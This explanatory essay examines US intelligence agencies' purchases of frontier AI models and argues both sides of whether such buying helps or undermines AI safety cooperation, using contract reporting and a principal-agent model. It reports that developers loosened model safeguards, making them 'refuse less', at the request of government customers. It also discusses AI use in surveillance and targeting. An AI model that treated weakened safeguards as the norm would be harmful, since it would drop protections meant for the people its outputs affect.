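# Intelligence agencies as buyers of frontier AI and as partners on AI safety

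## What intelligence agencies buy from AI companies, and what a safety partnership would ask of them

Intelligence agencies collect and analyse information, much of it secret, for governments. The United States has many, known together as the intelligence community. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources and writes assessments for the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with maps and imagery. In the past few years, these agencies have become customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

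Lawmakers, officials and some people who worry about dangerous AI also want the agencies to help with safety. This help can include warning AI companies about foreign spies, testing new models, or backing limits on what the companies release and build. People disagree about whether buying AI undermines this work. An agency that depends on ever better models has reasons to resist limits on them, but one that had never used a frontier model would have little to offer the company that made it. One option is to give the purchasing and the safety work to different bodies.

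### What the agencies use the models for

Much of the demand comes from the volume of material agencies collect. Every day the NSA takes in more foreign communications and electronic signals from radars and weapons than its analysts can read. David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the NSA was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". He said analysts would be much faster at comparing scattered pieces of information, which now takes them days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. A language model in this job goes through everything and selects a small part for a person to read. Since much of the material is foreign speech and text, the job also includes translation.

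Imbordino was mostly describing plans. The New York Times reported in May 2026, in an article that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, that the technology was already helping the military and the spy agencies, especially in finding intercepts that people had overlooked. Other uses are closer to office work. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) backs the CIA's use of AI tools to speed up the declassification and release of records from the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s inquiry into intelligence activities.

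Agencies also use AI for coding and cyber work. Anthropic's Mythos, unveiled in April 2026, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In an August New York Times report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), officials said the NSA uses versions of Mythos "experimentally". They said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in foreign ones.

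The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies or say which models the agency already had. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" can mean several things. The NSA could use a service that an AI company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or receive a model for security testing. Only some of these are purchases in the ordinary sense, and an agency that receives a model for testing may later want it for operations.

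### From the developer to the analyst's screen

Secret files sit on classified networks that are physically separate from the public internet, so an analyst can't work with them through a chatbot's website. Someone has to install the model on the classified network. Anthropic's Claude was an early case of this and is the best documented.

Anthropic trains Claude, producing a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Palantir, which were both already operating on classified networks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplies the servers. Amazon says its first "air-gapped" cloud for classified work, meaning one with no connection to the outside, dates from 2014. Palantir is a data-analysis company that sells to the military and the spy agencies. Officials use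 its AI Platform to work with their data and put questions to Claude. According to the partners' joint release, a managed service called Amazon SageMaker connects Claude to the platform.

All of this needs accreditation, a formal finding that a system is secure enough for a given kind of data. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Palantir's environment held Impact Level 6, which is granted by the Defense Information Systems Agency. According to The Decoder, that level covers data classified up to "Secret", so top-secret material needs more. Accreditation is slow and few companies have it, which helps to explain why Anthropic, a young AI developer, worked through two established contractors. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* likewise said that firms that had mastered government contracting had an advantage.

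Training a model on an agency's secrets would give analysts a very knowledgeable assistant, but it would also break the rule that people see only what their work requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the software company Unstructured, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that with such an assistant "compartmentalization goes out the window". For example, an analyst of Iraq could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia.

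The usual way round this is retrieval-augmented generation, which separates what a model learned in training from what it looks up. Contractors convert the agency's documents into a library that can be searched by meaning as well as by keyword. Suppose the Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches the library she has clearance for, finds the relevant intelligence reports and sends passages from them to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems then delete the exchange, and the model's weights do not change. The system could not answer a question about Chinese weapons, because neither her library nor the model's training data contains the secret reports.

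In this arrangement the agency buys a model and keeps the knowledge itself, which makes suppliers easier to replace. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon officials said that within months other models had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had run it on classified networks, though the officials had an interest in saying so.

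Because the network has no outside connection, the developer also depends on the customer and the cloud operator to look for misuse and to replace a model. On its commercial service, it can look for misuse itself and replace a model overnight. This dependence will matter for any promise about how an agency uses a model.

### Products and contracts

In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments could access them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could run in top-secret settings.

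Claude Gov also behaves differently from the public Claude. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reports that the company changed these models to "refuse less" when they handle classified data. The change has an innocent reason, since people who work with classified documents need a model that will process them. But it still means that Anthropic made a model less cautious for a customer. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders can't easily check this.

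OpenAI began by selling to the less secret part of the market. It has offered a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies since January 2025, and later grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government. Constellation Research's *Frontier AI companies land Department of Defense deals* describes OpenAI for Government as a source of expertise and tailored models for the Pentagon. In August 2026, a month after their public release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through a service authorised under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for unclassified cloud services. Defense One reported this as part of a wider growth in government access.

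The large announced contracts are military ones. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The figure is a ceiling, and what the Pentagon has actually spent may be far lower. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks:

- OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection
- Nvidia, the chipmaker
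- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle

Anthropic was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Level 7, which is for top-secret and other highly sensitive data. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to operate at these levels, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. An agreement to supply a model therefore does not prove that an analyst can use it.

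Pentagon and intelligence purchases overlap but are not the same. The Pentagon named intelligence as one of three purposes of the May agreements, alongside warfighting and administration, and the NSA and NGA are both part of the Defense Department. But the US government has two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program funds the CIA and the national work of the other agencies, while the Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that serves the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts the fiscal year 2026 requests at $81.9 billion for the national programme and $33.6 billion for the military one. The law requires the government to publish only the total request for the national programme, so the public cannot see what any one agency spends on AI.

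Intelligence agencies' arrangements with AI companies can also differ from the Pentagon's, so news about the Pentagon and an AI company may reveal little about the agencies. In May 2026 OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not include the NSA, which needed a separate deal to use the company's technology. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model. Both facts come from unnamed US officials in a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

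### The shortage of chips

Wiles had a practical reason for that decision. The agencies run their classified AI mainly on AWS, and by May 2026 those data centres did not have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT required. So the CIA, the NSA and others could not test or use OpenAI's latest models on their secret networks, regardless of what their contracts allowed. Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips.

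The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to close the gap, current and former officials told the New York Times. Part of the money would pay for buildings, since Grace Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. The administration was also shifting $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. Money alone would not solve the problem quickly, because companies cannot easily convert commercial data centres for classified work, which requires separate facilities that meet stricter rules. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks in the meantime, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

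The $9 billion is about 11 per cent of one year's budget request for the whole national intelligence programme. Congress had not approved the money when the report appeared, and no public record shows whether it has since. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its annual intelligence bill to the full Senate on 5 August 2026, but its amounts are in a classified schedule. Even if that schedule covers the chips, the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money through separate appropriations.

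Suppliers are responding to this demand. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos announced in July 2026 that they would run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for secret intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). AWS is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move their remaining in-house systems to its cloud. The credits depend on progress with the move and run until October 2030, according to Channel Dive. AWS says the CIA will use them. AWS is presumably offering the credits because agencies that accept will find it harder to leave its cloud.

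### In-Q-Tel: investing instead of buying

The agencies also put money into technology companies through In-Q-Tel, an independent non-profit that the CIA founded in 1999 because it felt it was missing what Silicon Valley was making. In-Q-Tel invests in young companies whose products might be useful to the intelligence agencies or the military. It receives around $100 million of public money a year and holds roughly $1 billion in assets, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). It has helped launch more than 800 companies.

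In-Q-Tel's stakes are small. According to Sherwood News, an In-Q-Tel executive said in 2020 that a typical investment was $1 million to $4 million, or about $1 million or less when the fund only bought shares in a very young company. Many deals include a "work program", in which the company develops its product further and government users try it. In-Q-Tel (2024) describes itself as a "non-controlling investor" that takes an observer's seat on the board and rights to information. The fund keeps any profits for its own purposes, according to its slides for the National Academies. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, measures success by how many products agencies test (pilots) and then keep using (adoptions).

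One of German's examples shows what the agencies gain from investing. The startup Altaeros was building a blimp that could carry a communications antenna without a ground crew. The blimp tore apart in the air during a demonstration for a government agency that German could not name. The agency suggested that the company buy stronger fabric from one of the military's own suppliers, and the next version worked. Investing lets an agency help shape a product early, instead of just rejecting a finished one that fails. The agency must still decide for itself whether to buy the result, and the investment gives it no control over the company.

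In-Q-Tel is not known to own part of any frontier AI developer. The big successes that German names are Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, neither of which builds frontier models. A stake could still exist, because the fund keeps some of its investments secret and the public part of its portfolio is long. But a stake of the usual size, four million dollars, would hardly matter. It would be a tiny share of a company like OpenAI, and it is a fiftieth of the ceiling on a single Pentagon contract of July 2025. In-Q-Tel has influenced this market mainly through its early backing of Palantir, which later brought Claude onto classified networks. Any financial interest the agencies have in frontier AI lies in contracts and chips.

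### What a safety partnership would ask

Here, a safety partnership means cooperation between an agency and AI developers or safety advocates on security, restraint, or both. For an agency that buys AI, "AI safety" involves several requests that differ greatly in what the agency would have to give up, though people often speak of it as a single cause that an agency either supports or does not.

Security means protecting AI companies, their model weights and their users' systems from theft and attack. The Senate's intelligence bill would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center helps share intelligence about threats with frontier developers. As a customer, the NSA wants the same security that safety advocates do, and it seems to have nothing to lose from the pilot. If Chinese spies copied the weights of a model the agency relies on, they would have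 the same tool and could study it for weaknesses.

Restraint on use covers limits on what customers, including the agency itself, may do with a model. How much the agency gives up depends on the limit. Under the contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising in May 2026, the NSA would not use the model on Americans' data. Officials told the New York Times that the spy agencies were comfortable with this, since the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans. A ban on breaking into foreign computers would be harder for the NSA to accept, because that is a central part of its work.

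Restraint on release means delaying or narrowing public access to a model. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public in 2026 for fear that criminals and others would misuse it, but the NSA still had access. An agency with early access loses nothing from the delay and may gain from it, because its opponents have to wait. A presidential order of June 2026 also offers the government up to 30 days of voluntary early access to the models that are best at hacking. An agency's support for a slow release is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a delay in its own access.

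The agencies would give up the most by agreeing to restraint on development, which means slowing or pausing the training of more capable models. They would have to wait for those models along with everyone else. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the country to slow down, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026, and people inside and outside the Trump administration have responded, "What about China?" They believe the United States is about six months ahead and fear losing that lead. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief data scientist, expressed the buyers' view when he said that the intelligence community "needs the frontier" in chips and models, on a timetable that matches the threat. A pause by American companies alone would leave the agencies without the next model while their main rival remained free to build its own. The agencies might see a pause quite differently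 if it also bound China and they could verify it.

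## The case that buying undermines the partnership

An agency that would lose its next model to a pause in AI development has a reason to advise against one. Critics of the agencies' purchases argue that buying also changes what AI companies build, makes the agencies less careful, hides failures from the public and keeps the companies quiet.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, have set out much of the argument. Khlaaf, now the institute's chief AI scientist, was a safety engineer at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, according to the institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) covers defence and national security as a whole, with intelligence gathering as one use among several. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center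 for Democracy and Technology (CDT), took up the subject in March 2026, when they supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Their concern was surveillance of Americans. Applying these arguments to what the CIA or the NSA buys therefore requires an inference, which is safer for some arguments than for others.

### Demand shapes the product

A company sells a model to an agency, and the agency's staff tell the company which tasks the model does badly. The company improves the model for those tasks in the hope of a larger contract. After several rounds, the model suits the agency's work much better, but the company has spent research time on the agency's problems that it could have spent on others.

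A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the government blacked out large parts. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the contracts all call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas that include intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions and threats to inform what they develop and release. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military users, including at combatant commands. Two further documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI for a model that refuses as little as possible, but both parties say these were drafts and that the final contract has no such term.

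The requests are backed by money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms' work with the Defense Department in the last fiscal year. Some of those firms were included only because they own a large stake in a company that won an award, so the total doesn't reliably show how much frontier developers earn from spy agencies.

The contracts show that both sides intended the customer to influence the models, but not how much the models changed. In one known case, Anthropic adjusted Claude Gov to refuse less with classified material. Scientific American reported during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also agreed to loosen safeguards for unclassified military systems. Demand could just as easily push a model towards safety, but a customer asks for the kinds of safety it needs itself. An agency has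 good reason to pay for a model that invents fewer sources, since its analysts will complain when they catch one, but little reason to pay for a slower release schedule.

### The buyer discounts the danger

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with an older question from engineering, "How safe is safe enough?" Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found formal risk analysis. He thought technical experts should estimate how likely a system was to hurt people, and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then test each system against such a limit. On one common scale for safety equipment, the strictest class may fail at most 0.01 per cent of the times it is needed, and the loosest up to 10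 per cent.

Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations rely on their own judgement instead, and use the race with China to justify accepting more risk. They call this "safety revisionism", because familiar terms stay in use while their meanings weaken. For example, a "safety case" used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. An AI company's version may support a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a number or a setting. An official who knows the older meaning could approve a model whose safety case meets only the newer one.

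A regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against the requirements for that kind of aircraft, and would learn little from a test of vehicles in general. Likewise, an agency learns little from a model's score on general puzzles about how well the model translates an intercepted phone call. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Gaza, where they say the Israeli military used models to help pick targets by transcribing and translating intercepted communications, despite the models' poor record with Arabic.

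A proper test takes time, and an agency that needs a model now has to weigh a known gain against a danger it might spend a year trying to measure. Once its analysts rely on the model, a bad test result also means taking the tool away from them. At that point, neither the agency nor the seller gains from a strict standard. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies also supply the Pentagon with "risk forecasting" about their own future products, which Khlaaf described to The Intercept as a conflict of interest.

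The Pentagon's record fits this account fairly well. It set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models for defence, then replaced it with a cell for rapid experimentation. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, add that the department has sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians. The present leadership's dislike of bureaucracy may explain those cuts better than any need for AI does. Buyers also sometimes object. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves cite the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and recommended against using them in operations.

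If the Pentagon replaced Claude within months, as its officials claim, it needed a frontier model but did not badly need that one. This suggests that a buyer will be more candid about one supplier's faults than about dangers that all frontier models share.

Khlaaf and Myers West regard the fear of losing control of advanced AI as speculative, and they blame AI safety organisations for helping to lower safety standards, so people who hold that fear cannot simply treat the two as allies. On their view, a partnership between an agency and a developer could itself be a way of approving unsafe systems. Someone who disagrees with them about catastrophic risk can still accept that a buyer in a hurry will lower safety standards.

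### Secrecy keeps failures from outsiders

When a chatbot gives the public dangerous advice, the people it harms can complain, journalists can repeat the test, and other companies can learn from the mistake. On a classified network, users may not talk about a failure, and the developer may not hear of it. A person whom a model wrongly flags as a suspect will probably never know it was involved. Khlaaf and Myers West describe this as military classification on top of companies' existing secrecy.

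Toh and Ayoub report that the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. They also suspect that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check how the systems perform, because many are proprietary.

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. In their brief in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT respond that the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful. Their main example is a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Government lawyers secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States, and the NSA collected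 those records for almost a decade. The groups also cite the NSA's warrantless wiretapping after September 2001 and the CIA's torture programme, for which the public saw the legal reasoning only years later.

Courts rarely correct this, the groups argue. A person who sues over surveillance must first show that it plausibly happened to them, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret. Even then, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege and ask the judge to dismiss the case. Agencies also don't have to publicly list their national security uses of AI. AI makes the data they hold more revealing. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location records from phones in the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search them. Such records may come without names, but an AI system can quickly match names to phones for thousands of people at once.

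This history is the critics' firmest evidence, because the programmes existed and secrecy hid them for years. But they all predate frontier models, and none required a commercial AI company. An agency that built its own model would keep the model's failures at least as secret. Buying also hides some problems from the developer, who would normally hear about them from customers. Hundreds of Google employees made this point in a letter to their chief executive in spring 2026, the Miami Herald reported. They asked him to refuse classified work because harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. Anthropic is in the same position. When Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

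The forum post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, for example by monitoring how officials use a system, but adds that this work is urgent and still needs to be done.

### The seller holds back its criticism

A developer that sells to an agency could lose the contract, its access to officials and its reputation as a trusted supplier if it publicly criticizes the agency. It may therefore withhold doubts that it would have published about an agency that wasn't a customer. Outsiders can't easily detect this, because a company with no complaints would also be silent.

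Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published in February 2026, contains evidence for both sides. In it the company said it had "never raised objections to particular military operations", as the critics would expect of a supplier. It also refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and kept to its refusal at the risk of losing the business. At least one seller has therefore criticised its customer in public on a matter of safety. The refusal still permitted a good deal of intelligence work. The ACLU and CDT, who praise the company, point to press reports that it did not object to the use of its tools on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

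Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk stood from March 2026 until a federal judge overturned it in August, and its rivals got the classified work. The ACLU and CDT say the government "punished" Anthropic for its stance. OpenAI told The Intercept that its own agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that is right, a company could get some limits by negotiating quietly, and Anthropic's rivals would learn to avoid a public fight.

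The punishment might also make firms afraid to contract with the Pentagon at all, as Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* predicted during the dispute. Companies that stayed away could speak freely without risking a contract. But they would probably be the ones with the strongest objections, which would leave the agencies with suppliers that had few objections to begin with.

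### Effort goes to the task that someone measures

Any of this can happen even if officials and engineers are not cynical. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how ordinary rewards can produce the same result when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them well. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may make more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

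A version with two tasks shows how this works. The worker puts effort t₁ into the first task and t₂ into the second. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each and pays a fixed wage β, plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second. The worker's gain, in money terms, is then:

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

C is the burden of effort on the worker, and it depends only on total effort. The last term is the burden of an uncertain income, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise in the two measures.

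An extra hour is equally tiring on either task. So if α₁ is larger than α₂, the worker will spend every hour on the first task, and will divide the time only if both tasks pay the same. The employer could raise α₂ to match α₁. But if the second task is very hard to measure, σ₂² is huge, so the bonus depends mostly on chance and the worker will want compensation for the risk. The employer may do better to cut α₁ instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it.

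In an intelligence agency, the first task is delivering intelligence and the second is avoiding harm from AI. Managers can count intercepts translated, reports written and warnings that reached the White House, but not the disasters that cautious decisions prevented. Agencies do not pay analysts by the report, but budgets, promotions and praise reward countable work much as α₁ does. An official who spends a month asking whether a new model is too dangerous to use has a month less to produce that work.

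The model fits intelligence agencies imperfectly. Intelligence is hard to measure too, since the number of reports does not show whether they were right, and many officials care about the law and the public even when no one rewards them for it. The model also depends on the two tasks competing, which is true of a pause in development but not of helping a developer guard its weights. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies include giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and proposals to give buying and safety to separate bodies follow the same logic.

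### A worked example, and the reply

Suppose a developer asks an agency whether to delay a new model. The delay would spare the public harm worth D, but the agency would lose intelligence worth G. If that loss is also a loss to the country, delay is right whenever D is greater than G. The agency bears all of G, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and the agency counts only a share s of it. It therefore advises delay only if sD is greater than G.

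If D is 10, G is 4 and s is 0.3, delay would leave the country better off by 6. But the agency compares sD, which is 3, with G and advises against delay.

An adviser who has no use for the model would avoid the agency's bias but could still give the wrong advice. This adviser sees all of D but ignores G, and so favours delay whenever there is any harm to avoid. If D is only 3, delay would prevent harm worth 3 and lose intelligence worth 4. The adviser would still recommend delay, while the agency, despite its bias, would correctly advise against it.

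| Harm that delay avoids (D), with G = 4 | Best choice | Agency that counts 30% of the harm | Adviser with no use for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Release | Release | Delay |
| 10 | Delay | Release | Delay |
| 15 | Delay | Delay | Delay |

With these numbers, the agency gives bad advice when D is between 4 and about 13.3 (G divided by s), and the outside adviser does when D is below 4. The agency's worst mistake leaves the country worse off by just over 9, compared with 4 for the adviser's. In general, the buyer's worst mistake is larger if the buyer counts less than half of the harm. But the outside adviser will be wrong more often if dangerous models are rare and most delays would prevent only small harms.

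The example also shows two cases in which a buyer's interest does no damage. An agency that counted all of the harm would always give the right advice, however much it wanted the model. An agency that keeps its own access, as the NSA did with Mythos, has a G close to zero, so it will support delay even if it counts very little of the harm.

Khlaaf and Myers West would probably also dispute G. They doubt that these models work well enough in defence to be worth much, and an agency that has already paid for one is badly placed to notice if they are right. Suppose G, the intelligence lost through delay, is really worth 1, but the agency believes it is worth 4. At D = 3, the outside adviser is now right to recommend delay. The agency would oppose delay even if it knew the true value of G, because it counts the harm as only 0.9.

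## The case that buying makes the partnership possible

In that example, the adviser who has no use for the model makes the mistake of ignoring the harm a delay would do. An agency that works with frontier models every day should understand that harm, and should also know a good deal about how the models fail. Defenders of the agencies' purchases begin with this argument and add that contracts give officials and developers a secure way to talk, that a customer wants its supplier's model to be reliable and well guarded, and that a supplier can bargain for limits on use.

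Most of the people who argue that buying makes the partnership possible have a stake in the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from government contracts, and the members of Congress who agree with them oversee the agencies that want the models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, has said that the intelligence community "needs the frontier," which is a reason to have the models but not a reason to think that having them makes AI safer.

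### Why the developers say they sell

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He said Anthropic had therefore worked to supply its models to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which used them for work including intelligence analysis and cyber operations. His main reason for selling is thus national defence. He treats safety as a condition of the sale, with two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Amodei also said the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own figure, and American spy agencies would have welcomed the decision anyway.

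OpenAI's reasons bear more directly on a safety partnership. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, OpenAI argued that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity". A government can't set sensible rules for a technology that its officials have never used. The company said it would build officials' understanding through contract negotiations and "ongoing operational work", and help them identify uses for which AI is not yet reliable enough. It added that companies should inform decisions about AI in government but not make them alone.

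When Claude became available to the spy agencies in November 2024, Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, made a more practical pitch, saying it would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis" and make officials more efficient, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Both companies may sincerely believe the loftier reasons, but a company that only wanted revenue could give the same ones. The case therefore depends on whether buying has the effects they describe.

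### What an agency learns by using a model

Suppose a translation model reverses the meaning of one intercepted message in 2,000. A tester who checks 500 messages has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reversals. An agency that puts 20,000 messages a day through the model will get about ten a day. If its linguists check one message in a hundred, they will catch a reversal about every ten days, and after a year they will have a few dozen examples and some idea of what causes them. An agency therefore learns from using the model only if it keeps checking the translations, and the critics doubt that a hurried buyer will do so.

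Some of this knowledge can reach the people who oversee the agencies. Mark Warner, one of the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, briefed them both on Mythos in spring 2026 (reported in Government Executive, 2026). OpenAI has also promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public bodies that oversee government uses of AI (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). The credits pay for OpenAI's own products, so the programme may win the company customers as well as help the overseers.

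An agency without access to frontier AI is in a weak position. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers. In April 2026 it did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to two sources who spoke to Axios (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), although the industries it works with were deeply worried about attacks using AI.

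But CISA could have had access without becoming a customer. An unnamed Anthropic official told Bloomberg that, before the limited release of Mythos, the company had briefed officials from CISA and from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, on what the model could do in attack and defence (*White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI*, carried by NDTV Profit). The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access through the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

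Members of Congress have mostly asked for access too. At a Politico conference in May 2026, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA should have access to the strongest hacking tools and that withholding them would be "insane" (reported by Nextgov/FCW and also published by Defense One as *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). He did not say that the NSA had to buy the tools, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. A statement at a House cybersecurity hearing in June (published by Tech Policy Press) praised President Trump's order on voluntary early access because the government could not be the last to understand such models.

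Compared with early access, a purchase would mostly add time and real material. Under the order, the government can have up to 30 days with a model. In the translation example, a tester who could run the agency's real messages for 30 days, with the same rate of checking, would find about three of the errors, which is enough to show that a problem exists but probably not enough to explain it. A tester who had only prepared puzzles to work with might find none. However, a developer could give a testing body more time and real material without selling it anything.

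### Cleared staff and a shared interest in security

If the NSA learns that a foreign spy service is trying to recruit an engineer at an AI company, it cannot give the details to a security manager who has no clearance. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, says that China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies". He says the country must rethink counterintelligence because the government no longer has full control (Defense One (2026)). On that view, agencies need people inside the companies they can share secrets with.

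A contract for classified work gives an AI developer staff with security clearances. Under the Pentagon agreement described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The Pentagon also planned a working group with leaders from the AI companies and cloud providers. These arrangements partly address critics' worry that a developer will never hear about failures on a classified network, but OpenAI accepts in its own principles that it may see little of what happens in the most sensitive settings.

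Developers can also get clearances and build good relations with agencies without selling to them. OpenAI recruited a former NSA director to its board in 2024, well over a year before it reached that agreement. According to Defense One, the NSA was holding extensive discussions with leading developers in August 2026 as it prepared for its part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

A relationship that rests on a supply contract can also suffer from disputes over supply. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later version of the model, amid the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). At the time, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber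 defence. Himes had said in May that the dispute had not yet set the agencies back but would become a "massive liability" for national security if it dragged on.

Depending on a model also gives an agency some of the developer's worries. In the earlier example, the agency counted only 30 per cent of the harm from a release. It would count a far larger share of the harm from stolen weights or from errors in its own reports, because much of that harm would fall on the agency itself. It would still count only a small share of harm that falls on others, such as fraud committed with the public version of the model.

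A customer with an interest in reliability may still turn down help. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This is Anthropic's side of the story, published during its dispute with the Pentagon.

### The CIA's cloud contract of 2013

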